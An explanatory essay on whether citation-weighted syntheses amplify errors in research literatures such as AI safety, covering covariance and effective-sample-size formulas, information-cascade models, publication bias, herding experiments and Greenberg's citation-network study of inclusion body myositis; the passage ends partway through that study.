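# Does weighting evidence by citations amplify errors in the AI safety literature?

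## What it means to weigh evidence by citations

People and AI tools that summarise research often give more weight to papers with more citations. This amplifies errors when the papers that are wrong about a question are also the most cited, and reduces them when the wrong papers are rarely cited. The effect can therefore differ from one claim to the next, and we need evidence to determine it.

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Researchers test models, try to understand their internal workings, prove theorems about idealised agents and write policy proposals. The field is small and moves fast. Much of its work appears as preprints, posted before or without peer review, and as posts on forums such as LessWrong. Citation weighting could plausibly go wrong here, because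 a few early texts frame many of the debates and a correction may appear in a forum post that no citation index counts.

### Citations, syntheses and primary evidence

*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) points out that the word "citation" covers both an entry in a paper's reference list and the statement in the text that refers to it. A citation count is the number of papers that refer to a work, whether they build on it, dispute it or mention it as background. Bornmann and Leibel report a survey that asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 citations, 54% of which had little or no influence on the author who made them. They also report that most studies of citation accuracy find errors in 10% to 20% of citations.

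A synthesis is a summary, such as a review article, survey paper or AI-written report, that combines several sources into one judgement on a claim. Primary evidence is a paper or dataset that tests the claim. A paper that repeats the claim in its introduction and cites another source for it adds no primary evidence. A good synthesis must therefore distinguish consensus from repetition, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks the independence of evidence above the number of citations.

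### Where the weighting happens

A citation-weighted synthesis gives a source more influence on the conclusion the more often other papers cite it, whether by an explicit rule or in effect. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used an explicit rule in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* to map what physicists believe about high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at temperatures the standard theory cannot explain. They gathered 179,538 publications and kept the most-cited 10% from each year. A language model then scored each remaining paper from 0 to 5 on its support for nine candidate mechanisms. In one part of the analysis, the team multiplied each score by the paper's citation count and by a factor that favours newer methods, so citations affected both which papers were included and how much each one counted.

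The reweighting increased support for explanations based on charge density waves in cuprates, the family of materials with the most papers. Cheng and colleagues warn that citation patterns need not reflect truth and that their method cannot tell a supportive citation from a critical one. Weighting by influence is a reasonable way to describe what a community believes, but it becomes risky when a reader treats the result as showing which explanation is correct.

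Other systems use citations to decide which papers to include. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that writes survey papers. For each section, it ranks candidate papers by relevance, academic impact and recent popularity, then averages the ranks. Recent popularity is measured entirely by citation counts, and the impact score combines citations with the author's influence and the venue's reputation. The system also adds any paper cited by at least two of the papers it finds first. This step is useful because a search for "large language models" can miss the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind them, since its title and abstract never mention the topic. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Pathfinder, an astronomy search tool that weights papers by date and citations before a language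 model judges how far they agree.

Most weighting is less visible than this. Google Scholar states that its ranking considers how often and how recently other works have cited a document. *Google Scholar’s Ranking Algorithm*, a 2009 study, compared rank with citations for 1,364,757 articles and found that citation count had the most weight. It concluded that the engine was better for finding standard literature than for finding valuable but little-known work. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, combines text similarity with citation count in its relevance score. When a user browses without a text search, it lists the most cited works first by default, according to its help page *Searching*.

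Reviewers weight evidence by citations without deciding to when they read only the first thirty search results, or when they start from the famous papers and follow their references. AI tools can do the same when they work from memory. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models over-cite popular and older papers. In all these cases, a paper that isn't retrieved gets zero weight. If a paper's chance of retrieval is proportional to its citations, and the reviewer counts every retrieved paper equally, the result will on average be close to weighting papers explicitly by citations.

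### The case for weighting by citations

The preprint server arXiv received more than 280,000 submissions in 2025, nearly three times as many as a decade earlier, according to Bao and colleagues. Nobody can read them all, so a synthesis needs some filter. A filter that matches only words will treat a landmark study and a weak imitation of it alike.

Citations also pool the judgement of people who know the subject. Bornmann and Leibel compare this with a contest at an English livestock show, which Francis Galton described in 1907. The 787 entrants guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was 1,207 pounds, when the ox weighed 1,198. Individual mistakes cancel in a large crowd, and the random error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of judgements. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, called the researchers whose references he collected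 his "army of indexers". If 500 authors had each judged a paper on its merits, their 500 citations would be good evidence of its quality. A mistake is also more likely to be found in a paper that hundreds of people build on than in an unread one, because it has many chances to spoil somebody's experiment.

The ox and the army of indexers both depend on independent judgement. The case for weighting by citations weakens because researchers can see citation counts, and search engines show them highly cited papers first. A paper may then gain citations because it already has them, which sociologists of science call the Matthew effect. In the extreme case, known as an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and set aside their own evidence. Bornmann and Leibel stress that errors that spread this way do not average out, even in very large datasets.

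### When weighting enlarges an error

Take a single claim and the papers that tested it. Let s be a paper's finding, +1 if it supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it, and let c be the paper's citations. The citation-weighted verdict is

S = Σ(c·s) / Σc

S ranges from −1 (complete rejection) to +1 (complete support). If the sum includes papers that only repeat the claim, they raise the claim's apparent support without adding data, which is amplification by citation. The formula can mislead even when those papers are excluded.

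Define a paper's error as its finding minus the truth. A paper that supports a false claim has an error of +1 − (−1) = 2, and a paper that rejects the claim has an error of 0. The weighted average error is Σ(c·error) / Σc, or, after dividing top and bottom by the number of papers, mean(c·error) / mean(c). The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so mean(c·error) equals mean(c) × mean(error) + Cov(c, error). Substituting this gives

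weighted average error = plain average error + Cov(c, error) / mean(c)

If a synthesis counted every paper equally, its error would be the plain average error. Weighting by citations adds a term to this, which makes a shared error larger only if the papers that err in that direction also have more citations than the rest.

Eom and Jo (2014) used the same identity in *Generalized friendship paradox in complex networks* to explain why a scientist's co-authors have, on average, more citations than the scientist. They wrote the added term as the correlation between weight and trait, times the standard deviations of both, divided by the mean weight. The term has the same sign as the correlation, so a negative correlation reverses the effect. A given correlation matters more when the weights are more uneven, so even a modest one can change the verdict when a few papers hold most of the citations.

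Suppose ten papers test a false claim and have 500, 200, 100, 50, 50, 20, 20, 20, 20 and 20 citations. Three wrongly support the claim. The table shows how the citation-weighted result changes depending on which three are wrong.

| Citations of the three wrong papers | Plain average error | Added by weighting | Weighted average error | Verdict S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 200, 100 | 0.60 | +1.00 | 1.60 | +0.60 |
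| 200, 50, 50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 0.60 | −0.48 | 0.12 | −0.88 |

Although seven in ten papers are right in every row, the citation-weighted result shifts from clear support for the false claim to near-unanimous rejection of it.

A positive covariance can arise without dishonesty. Citation bias, the habit of citing papers that support a claim more often than comparable papers that weaken it, can produce one whenever the supporting papers are wrong. Bornmann and Leibel give an example from medicine, where Jannot and colleagues found in 2013 that authors favour statistically significant results when citing, which may make treatments look more effective than they are. The test is hard to apply because, although citation counts are easy to collect, measuring errors requires knowing the truth or having a good stand-in, such as a large replication.

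### Fewer sources than the count suggests

Weighting has a second cost, which remains even when citations and errors are unrelated. A verdict that leans on a few papers inherits their accidents. The effective number of sources measures this loss by asking how many equally weighted, independent sources would carry as much information as the set at hand. For unequal weights the statistician Leslie Kish gave the formula

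effective number = (Σc)² / Σc²

*balance* (2023), a paper on software for reweighting survey samples, derives Kish's formula. If the papers' random errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, σ², the weighted average has variance σ²·Σc² / (Σc)². A plain average of n papers has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

The ten papers above have 1,000 citations in total, and the squares of their citation counts add up to 307,000. Dividing the square of the total, 1,000,000, by 307,000 gives about 3.3, so weighting by citations leaves a reader with roughly as much information as three equally weighted papers would give. The variance of the weighted verdict is about three times that of a plain average of all ten.

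The effective number of 3.3 rests on Kish's assumptions and could be too low or too high if they fail. If the paper with 500 citations had 25 times as much data as a paper with 20, then 25 times the weight would be about right, and the unequal weights would lose no information. But citation counts need not match the amount of data. Papers that share a dataset or copy one another's methods also tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the true effective number below 3.3.

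### Inherited, enlarged and entrenched errors

A synthesis can repeat an error without amplifying it. Suppose all ten papers support the false claim. The plain verdict and the weighted verdict are then both +1. Weighting adds nothing to the error already in the literature, because all the papers make the same error, however often they are cited.

Now an eleventh paper, too new to have any citations, gets the right answer. The plain verdict drops from 1 to 0.82 at once, while the weighted verdict stays at 1 until somebody cites the new paper. The weighting has made the error harder to correct, although it did not enlarge the error to begin with. A study showing that authors keep citing a refuted paper is evidence of slow correction, but it does not show whether the much-cited papers were wrong more often than the others.

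A claim can also gain more acceptance than its evidence warrants and still be true. Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), a study of one belief about a muscle disease, uses the term "unfounded authority" for general acceptance that comes from the pattern of citations and exceeds what the primary evidence supports. Greenberg studied it with a claim-specific citation network, a map of every paper that states one claim and the citations each paper gives to support it.

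Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, mapped the citations behind two familiar figures: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Across 3,693 documents, only about 1.5% of the sources cited for these figures offered original data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in documents that had no data or did not contain the number at all, so on this evidence both figures have unfounded authority.

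Puy and colleagues then recalculated the shares from the available datasets and models. Irrigation's share of grain production, which they used to check the crop figure, ranged from 18% to 50%, and its share of water withdrawals from 45% to 90%. The familiar numbers fall inside those ranges. Four-fifths of the simulations put the grain share below 40%, so that figure looks somewhat high, but the data do not rule it out. The citation maps showed that little evidence supported the numbers, but a separate calculation was needed to check whether they could be right.

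## Models and experiments on copying other people's judgements

A crowd can correct its members' mistakes if they judge independently. Two economic models show how badly a crowd can do when its members watch one another, even if they all reason perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the effect its usual name, an informational cascade. Banerjee (1992) modelled the same effect separately in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

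In both models, people choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example from academic publishing. A referee who can't judge a paper perfectly and learns that another journal rejected it has reason to lean towards rejection. If that referee also rejects it, the next referee has even more reason to reject it, although the second rejection may have been based largely on the first.

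### How two matching choices end learning

Suppose a line of researchers must each accept or reject a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to the right answer with probability p = 0.7. The signals are independent, and a researcher whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

Ana goes first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it, and in this example she accepts the claim. Ben can work out from her choice that her signal favoured the claim. If his also favours it, he accepts. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin.

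Suppose Ben also accepts the claim, and Chloe, who is next, has a signal against it. Her signal cancels Ana's, leaving only Ben's choice to consider. After Ana's acceptance, Ben had an 85% chance of accepting a true claim (70% from a favourable signal, plus half of the remaining 30% from the coin) and a 65% chance of accepting a false one. His acceptance is therefore weak evidence for the claim. Chloe should believe it with probability 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), or about 57%, so she accepts it despite her own signal.

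Chloe would also have accepted the claim if her signal had favoured it, so Dev, the next in line, learns nothing about her signal from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he accepts too, as does everyone after him. A hundred acceptances contain only the information from Ana's signal and Ben's choice.

In Banerjee's best-known example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general knowledge favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private signals that B is better, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal offsets the one implied by that choice, so she goes by general knowledge and picks A. Everyone else follows, although the group's combined evidence makes it almost certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would the rest. Banerjee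 calls this loss of information a "herd externality", because joining the herd is sensible for the individual but harms those who come later.

### The chance of a wrong cascade

We can find how often the line of researchers settles on the wrong answer by taking them in pairs. If the claim is true, Ana and Ben both accept it with probability p(1+p)/2, which is 0.595 when p = 0.7. They both reject it with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, or 0.195, and disagree with probability p(1−p), or 0.21.

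If they disagree, everyone can tell that their signals were opposite. The signals cancel, and the next pair starts afresh with the same odds. Let W be the long-run chance of a wrong cascade. It equals the chance that the current pair starts one, plus the chance that they disagree multiplied by W:

W = (1−p)(2−p)/2 + p(1−p)·W

Solving for W gives

W = (1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]

At p = 0.7 this is about 25%. Disagreement rarely delays a cascade for long, since the chance that five pairs in a row disagree is about 0.04%.

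If 101 researchers with the same signals voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong about 13 times in a million. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that even 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, produce a correct majority about 94% of the time.

The result depends somewhat on what people do when their evidence is balanced. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), assumes they follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin. Their choices then reveal more about their signals, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to (1−p)² / [p² + (1−p)²]. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer under each arrangement.

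| Signal accuracy, p | One person alone | Cascade, ties by coin | Cascade, ties by own signal | Majority of 101 independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 31% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 16% | 0.001% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 6% | below 0.001% |

People in a cascade copy others because they do better that way than they would alone, but they lose nearly all the benefit of combining many independent judgements.

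Cascades also make agreement a poor guide to the truth. If five independent advisers with p = 0.7 all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time, by a formula that Sasahara and colleagues give for unanimous panels. If the first five researchers in the line all agree, and ties are broken by tossing a coin, they are right only 75% of the time, and this is still true if the first 500 agree. Somebody who sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether they were reached independently.

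### Why cascades break easily

Because a cascade contains so little information, a small amount of new evidence can end it. In the coin-flip model, a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal is enough to make the next person use her own evidence again, even if millions have already copied. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, at p = 0.75, a line of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time with no public signals, 86% with an average of one, and 98% with an average of ten.

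The order in which people choose also matters. If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies her and the group learns nothing more. A well-informed person who chooses later can break a cascade, because she has reason to trust her own evidence over the crowd's. So if newcomers to AI safety defer to a few early experts, those experts' mistakes could last longer than less respected people's mistakes, even if the experts make fewer.

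Researchers could check this predicted fragility against real citation histories. If authors repeat a claim only because others do, one good contrary study should change many minds. If they keep repeating it after they learn of the study, something else is probably sustaining the belief, such as a career built on it or a dislike of standing apart. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity from penalties or from a wish to conform gets stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade does not. The model doesn't cover authors who never see the contrary study, because it assumes that public signals reach everyone, and a paper with no citations does not.

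### Twenty reports that count as two

Sources can share mistakes, and copying is an extreme case of this general problem. Treating each source as separate evidence counts a shared mistake once for every source that contains it.

Suppose n reports each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The average of the reports has variance σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ]/n. An average of m independent reports has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally precise:

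m = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

Twenty reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent reports, and a thousand are worth 2.0. However many reports there are, they can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed such limits for decision-makers who consult several experts, and found them "remarkably low".

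Shared mistakes reduce the information in a set of sources further, beyond the loss from unequal weights that Kish's formula measures. If m₀ is Kish's number and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the effective number of sources is 1 / [ρ + (1−ρ)/m₀]. The ten papers in the earlier example had a Kish number of 3.3 when weighted by citations. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 1.5 independent papers.

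*RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 AI systems that judge other AI systems' answers, using three collections of rated answers. The average correlation between judges was 0.49 on two collections and 0.71 on the third. At those correlations, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.0 independent judges on the first two collections and 1.4 on the third. An AI model had written the reference ratings for the third collection. The formula for these limits requires the correlation between the judges' errors. If the reported correlations are between their scores instead, the limits may be too low, because good judges also agree when they are all right.

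The effective number also does not determine how often a majority vote will be right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a case in which, with some fixed probability, all the voters copy one common signal, and otherwise they all vote independently. If that probability is 0.5 and each signal is right 70% of the time, the correlation between any two votes is 0.5, and 101 votes have an effective number of about 2. Yet the majority is right about 85% of the time, because the 101 voters vote independently half the time. Two independent voters who settled ties with a coin would be right only 70% of the time. To judge how much a shared mistake matters, a reviewer therefore needs to know how the sources came to agree as well as how closely they agree.

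### Why a literature is not a queue

A paper usually gives the methods, results and reasoning behind its verdict, and anyone can check them. In the cascade model, the group eventually gets the right answer if people can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. Every signal then adds to the shared evidence, and a long enough run of contrary evidence changes what people do.

Readers who cannot see the raw evidence learn more from a paper that puts the probability of a claim at 60% than from one that simply accepts it. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that cascades need not form when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because small differences in evidence then produce small differences in what they do. Very strong evidence also helps. In the review's standard setting, with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, groups are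 certain to learn the truth in the long run if and only if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. A mathematical proof or a very large replication comes close to a signal of unlimited strength.

Citation counts omit most of this information. Someone who judges a paper by its citation count is worse off than Chloe, who could at least tell acceptance from rejection.

Reading also takes time, and people have less reason to collect their own evidence when they can already see what others think. The cascade model is therefore most plausible for claims that authors mention in passing, such as a background statistic in an introduction, and least plausible for claims their own work depends on. Greenberg suggested that the belief about a muscle disease was an information cascade. That belief spread partly through papers that had no data on it.

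### When negative results go unpublished

Published evidence can also mislead readers who look at all of it and copy nobody. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly. Each test supports a false claim with probability α (a false positive) and fails to support a true one with probability β (a false negative). Journals publish all the positive results but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each publication, without allowing for the unpublished results. The process stops when their belief in the claim is high enough for them to accept it as fact or low enough for them to discard it.

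Suppose the false positive rate α is 0.05 and the false negative rate β is 0.2. A positive result then multiplies the odds on the claim by (1−β)/α, which is 16, and a negative result multiplies them by β/(1−α), about 0.21. Suppose also that 100 tests of a false claim produce 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. A reader who saw them all would have no doubt that the claim was false. If journals published all 5 positive results but only 5 of the negative ones, the reader's odds in favour of the false claim would rise more than 400-fold. The evidence would balance if the reader saw about nine negative results alongside the 5 positive ones.

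Less accurate tests make the problem worse. With β at 0.4 and a strict standard of proof, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to be accepted unless negative results were at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. They cite a review of 74 registered antidepressant studies to show how far actual publication rates can fall below that. In the review, 37 of the 38 positive studies appeared as positive results, while only 3 of the 24 negative studies appeared as negative results and another 5 appeared as positive ones.

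Demanding more evidence makes a wrong conclusion more certain if each new publication, on average, raises belief in a false claim. Researchers who try many analyses and report the one that works increase this risk, because their true rate of false positives is higher than readers assume. In one of the model's examples, the stated rate is 5% and the true rate is 25%, and some false claims become accepted even when journals publish every result.

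In the model, true claims almost always became accepted facts, and the community's initial opinion usually made little difference. False claims were accepted less often when negative results became easier to publish as belief in the claim grew. This is plausible, since editors like surprising results. Nissen and colleagues cite studies of body symmetry and mating success in animals as an example. The early papers all reported strong links, but negative findings became more common once the idea was well known.

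Readers in this model give every published paper the same weight, so the error arises before anyone cites anything. In the covariance formula, publication bias raises the unweighted average error, which would remain even in a synthesis without citation weights.

### Whether scientists should share less

Sharing every result can also have a drawback, because what scientists believe affects what they test next. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) used a computer to simulate scientists who learn from their own experiments and from those of colleagues they are in touch with. The scientists are like doctors choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better so far and passes the results on.

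In Zollman's model, if every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck with a new treatment can lead them all to abandon it even though it is better. Nobody then collects the data that would show the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, news of the bad results spreads slowly, and some doctors keep using the new treatment long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman found that, in some circumstances, the community was more likely to reach the truth when its members knew less about one another's results, but it took longer to do so.

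Unlike Chloe and Dev, these doctors share all their data, but they can still reach the wrong conclusion because they stop producing data on the option they have rejected. Something similar could happen in a research field if an early, well-known result persuaded everyone that a method did not work.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the settings of the simulations and found that the advantage of having fewer links was not robust. It appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and two options that are almost equally good. Under other settings, communities that share everything do about as well and reach an answer faster. A 2016 preprint of the paper calls reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

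Zollman's simulated groups benefit when some people keep testing the unpopular option. A funder could also bring this about by paying for such tests while everybody continued to share results. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare several ways to keep research varied and warn that they can also delay agreement on a correct theory. These models therefore give little reason to hide results or citations, but some reason to fund a second look at questions that seem closed, if the expense is small compared with the harm of being wrong.

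### Urns, songs and votes

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested whether real people form cascades. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and a second urn held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six students then took turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Each draw had a 2/3 chance of pointing to the correct urn, and students earned money if they were right.

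In the main version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the order of the draws made one possible. In these cascades, students announced the urn that earlier guesses favoured, even when their own ball suggested the other, and some of the cascades led to the wrong urn. The experiment shows that cascades can arise among people who have no reason to please each other and are paid only for being right.

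Later work suggests that people copy less than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this kind. A person who wants to be right should abandon her own signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against the signal were greater than two to one. This stubbornness cost participants money, but unlike the copying by Banerjee's restaurant-goers, it revealed their private evidence to the people who came after them.

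Most judgements of quality are vaguer than guesses about an urn, where there is a right answer and everybody knows how reliable each draw is. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

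Different songs won in different worlds, which should not have happened if popularity simply reflected quality. One song that came 26th among visitors who saw no download counts came first in one world and 40th in another. Showing the counts also widened the gap between hits and flops. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but luck could make a large difference to the rest. Results varied more between worlds, and the gap between hits and flops was wider, when the website listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the screen. Listing songs this way closely resembles how a search engine puts highly cited papers at the top.

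In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) waited until the songs had a popularity ranking, then inverted it for some of the 12,207 participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became at least partly real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, however, and participants who saw the inverted ranking downloaded fewer songs overall. A misleading ranking can therefore have a long but temporary effect, at least when people can easily judge the items for themselves. Research is harder to judge, because checking an experiment can take months rather than the few minutes it takes to listen to a song.

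Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a working news website where users could vote comments up or down. Of 101,281 comments, they randomly chose some to receive a single fake up-vote or down-vote as soon as the comment was posted. A fake up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. A fake down-vote had no lasting effect, because other users voted the comment back up. The herding appeared in discussions of politics, culture and business, but not in those of economics or technology.

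If scientists respond to early judgements the way these voters responded to up-votes and down-votes, undeserved early praise will tend to last, while unfair early criticism will tend to be corrected. The literature would then contain more overrated papers than underrated ones. But voting on a comment has almost no consequences for the voter, whereas a scientist who cites a bad paper risks at least some embarrassment, so the effect may differ in size among scientists.

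### Experiments on how scientists judge papers

A few experiments have tested how researchers react to the status of real papers. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited*, ran the survey of authors that Bornmann and Leibel report. The survey varied whether respondents saw the citation count of a paper they had cited. Seeing a low count made them think less of the paper.

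The same survey contains evidence against the idea that people cite famous papers without reading them. Citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely as others to reflect a real influence on the citing author. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that researchers read a paper more carefully if they expect it to be good. Having more close readers could help expose errors in famous papers. Errors in obscure papers would be more likely to survive, though few people would be relying on them. The greater danger is that readers will skim a correct but obscure paper that contradicts a famous one because it has few citations.

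An author's reputation can have a much larger effect. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent several hundred reviewers a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known early-career researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only Smith's. All of them had the full text, so access to the evidence does not stop people from relying on status. However, the experiment used only one paper, and nobody knows what the right decision was. Reviewers who trust a Nobel laureate's work more than a novice's may be making reasonable use of a track record.

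Researchers can count wrong answers only in the urn experiments, because only those have known correct answers. But the participants can't inspect anyone else's ball or draw a second one, whereas scientists can examine each other's evidence and collect more. The studies of songs, comments and papers are more realistic about how people form opinions. They show convincingly that visible popularity changes those opinions, but not that it makes a research literature less accurate, because that depends on whether the popular papers are wrong more often than the rest.

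A more direct test would use papers whose findings large replications have since confirmed or overturned. Researchers could show readers these papers with randomly assigned citation counts, ask what they concluded, and see whether high counts led them to believe more of the false findings. They could also show some readers only the conclusions of earlier readers, and show others the reasons as well, to measure how much it helps that papers include their reasoning. The experiment still wouldn't capture how real citations build up over years, or how careers come to depend on them.

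## Studies that trace one claim through its citations

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg traced the support for a belief he suspected of being an information cascade. The belief concerns inclusion body myositis, a disease that slowly weakens muscles and has no effective treatment. In the early 1990s, Askanas and Engel's laboratory proposed that patients' muscle fibres make too much β amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. By the time of Greenberg's study, at least 200 papers had presented this as likely or established.

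### How Greenberg mapped the claim

Greenberg searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for work in English that might link muscle disease to β amyloid or its precursor molecules. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed whether these molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres. He copied out every statement about this and the references cited for it, 675 citations in all. A standard citation database records only that one paper refers to another, so it can't distinguish a citation for the claim from one for, say, a staining method.

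He sorted the papers into studies with primary data on patients' muscle, experiments on cells or animals, reviews of the disease, and other papers. He also sorted the citations by whether the citing sentence supported the claim (636), was neutral (18) or was critical of it (21).

To find out which papers the field treated as authorities, Greenberg used a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised for ranking web pages. Each paper has two scores. Its authority score, a, is the sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it, and its hub score, h, is the sum of the authority scores of the papers it cites. If A(i, j) is 1 when paper i cites paper j and 0 otherwise, then

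a(j) = Σᵢ A(i, j)·h(i)  and  h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j)·a(j)

A computer starts with equal scores and applies the two rules in turn, rescaling each time, until the scores stop changing. A paper therefore gains authority when reviews that cite other authorities also cite it. The scores depend only on which papers cite which, so a paper can rank as an authority even if its experiments are weak.

The ten papers with the most authority all favoured the claim. Four had primary data on patients. Five described experiments on cells or animals, which cannot show what happens in patients' muscles, and the tenth was a review.

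### Where the citations went

Greenberg compared ten papers with primary evidence, of which four supported the claim and six refuted or weakened it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, and the six critical papers received 6%.

All four supportive papers came from Askanas and Engel's laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Greenberg faulted them for not giving the number of affected fibres and for using antibodies that could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor protein.

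Three of the critical papers came from other laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. They reported precursor molecules in regenerating fibres in every muscle disease the team examined, so these molecules are a poor explanation for any one disease. One of the two also reported that immune cells invading the muscle produce β amyloid and its precursors.

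The laboratory's own contrary results attracted as little attention as everyone else's. Its members never cited their paper on immune cells, although they cited other primary papers on β amyloid 104 times. Nobody in the network argued against the critical data. The neglect may not have been deliberate. Greenberg suggests that many authors may not have known about the critical papers, since no review mentioned them, and that a negative finding leaves researchers little to build on in later work.

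The supportive papers were particularly useful for justifying cell and animal experiments, because an animal engineered to overproduce the precursor is a model of the disease only if patients overproduce it too. Greenberg found 17 papers reporting such experiments. Of their 32 citations to primary data, 31 went to the four supportive papers.

He also counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths rose 777-fold to 220,553. By 2007 there were 21 critical citations and 28 critical paths. One review from 2001 lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%.

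Path counts grow by multiplication. If 20 papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they add 80 two-step paths without anybody doing a new experiment. The figure of 220,553 therefore greatly overstates how many separate reasons readers had to believe the claim. It is more useful for showing how much of the discussion relied on a few reviews. Adding a few references to those reviews could have changed what everyone who relied on them read.

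### Citations that changed the claim

Some authors cited contrary evidence as if it were favourable, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. In 1993, Leclerc and colleagues reported finding neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and finding them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this work as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

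Greenberg concedes that readers might disagree about whether a few positive fibres confirm the claim. He has a stronger case against one of the three papers, which cited Leclerc and colleagues as evidence that the precursor protein accumulates in fibres with vacuoles, the small cavities typical of the disease. Three of Leclerc's patients had such fibres, but none of the three had the protein.

In citation transmutation, papers cite a hypothesis as fact without new data. Askanas, Engel and a colleague wrote in 1992 that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A 2006 paper cited them when it stated as fact that β amyloid deposits appear before the vacuoles. The order matters because a protein that appears late is unlikely to start the damage.

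The same claim about timing also rested on dead-end citations, which lead to papers that don't address it. A 1998 paper cited three earlier studies as demonstrating that the precursor protein becomes abnormal before other changes occur. Two had offered this only as a hypothesis, and the third did not discuss it. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting the timing claim, of which nine were dead ends.

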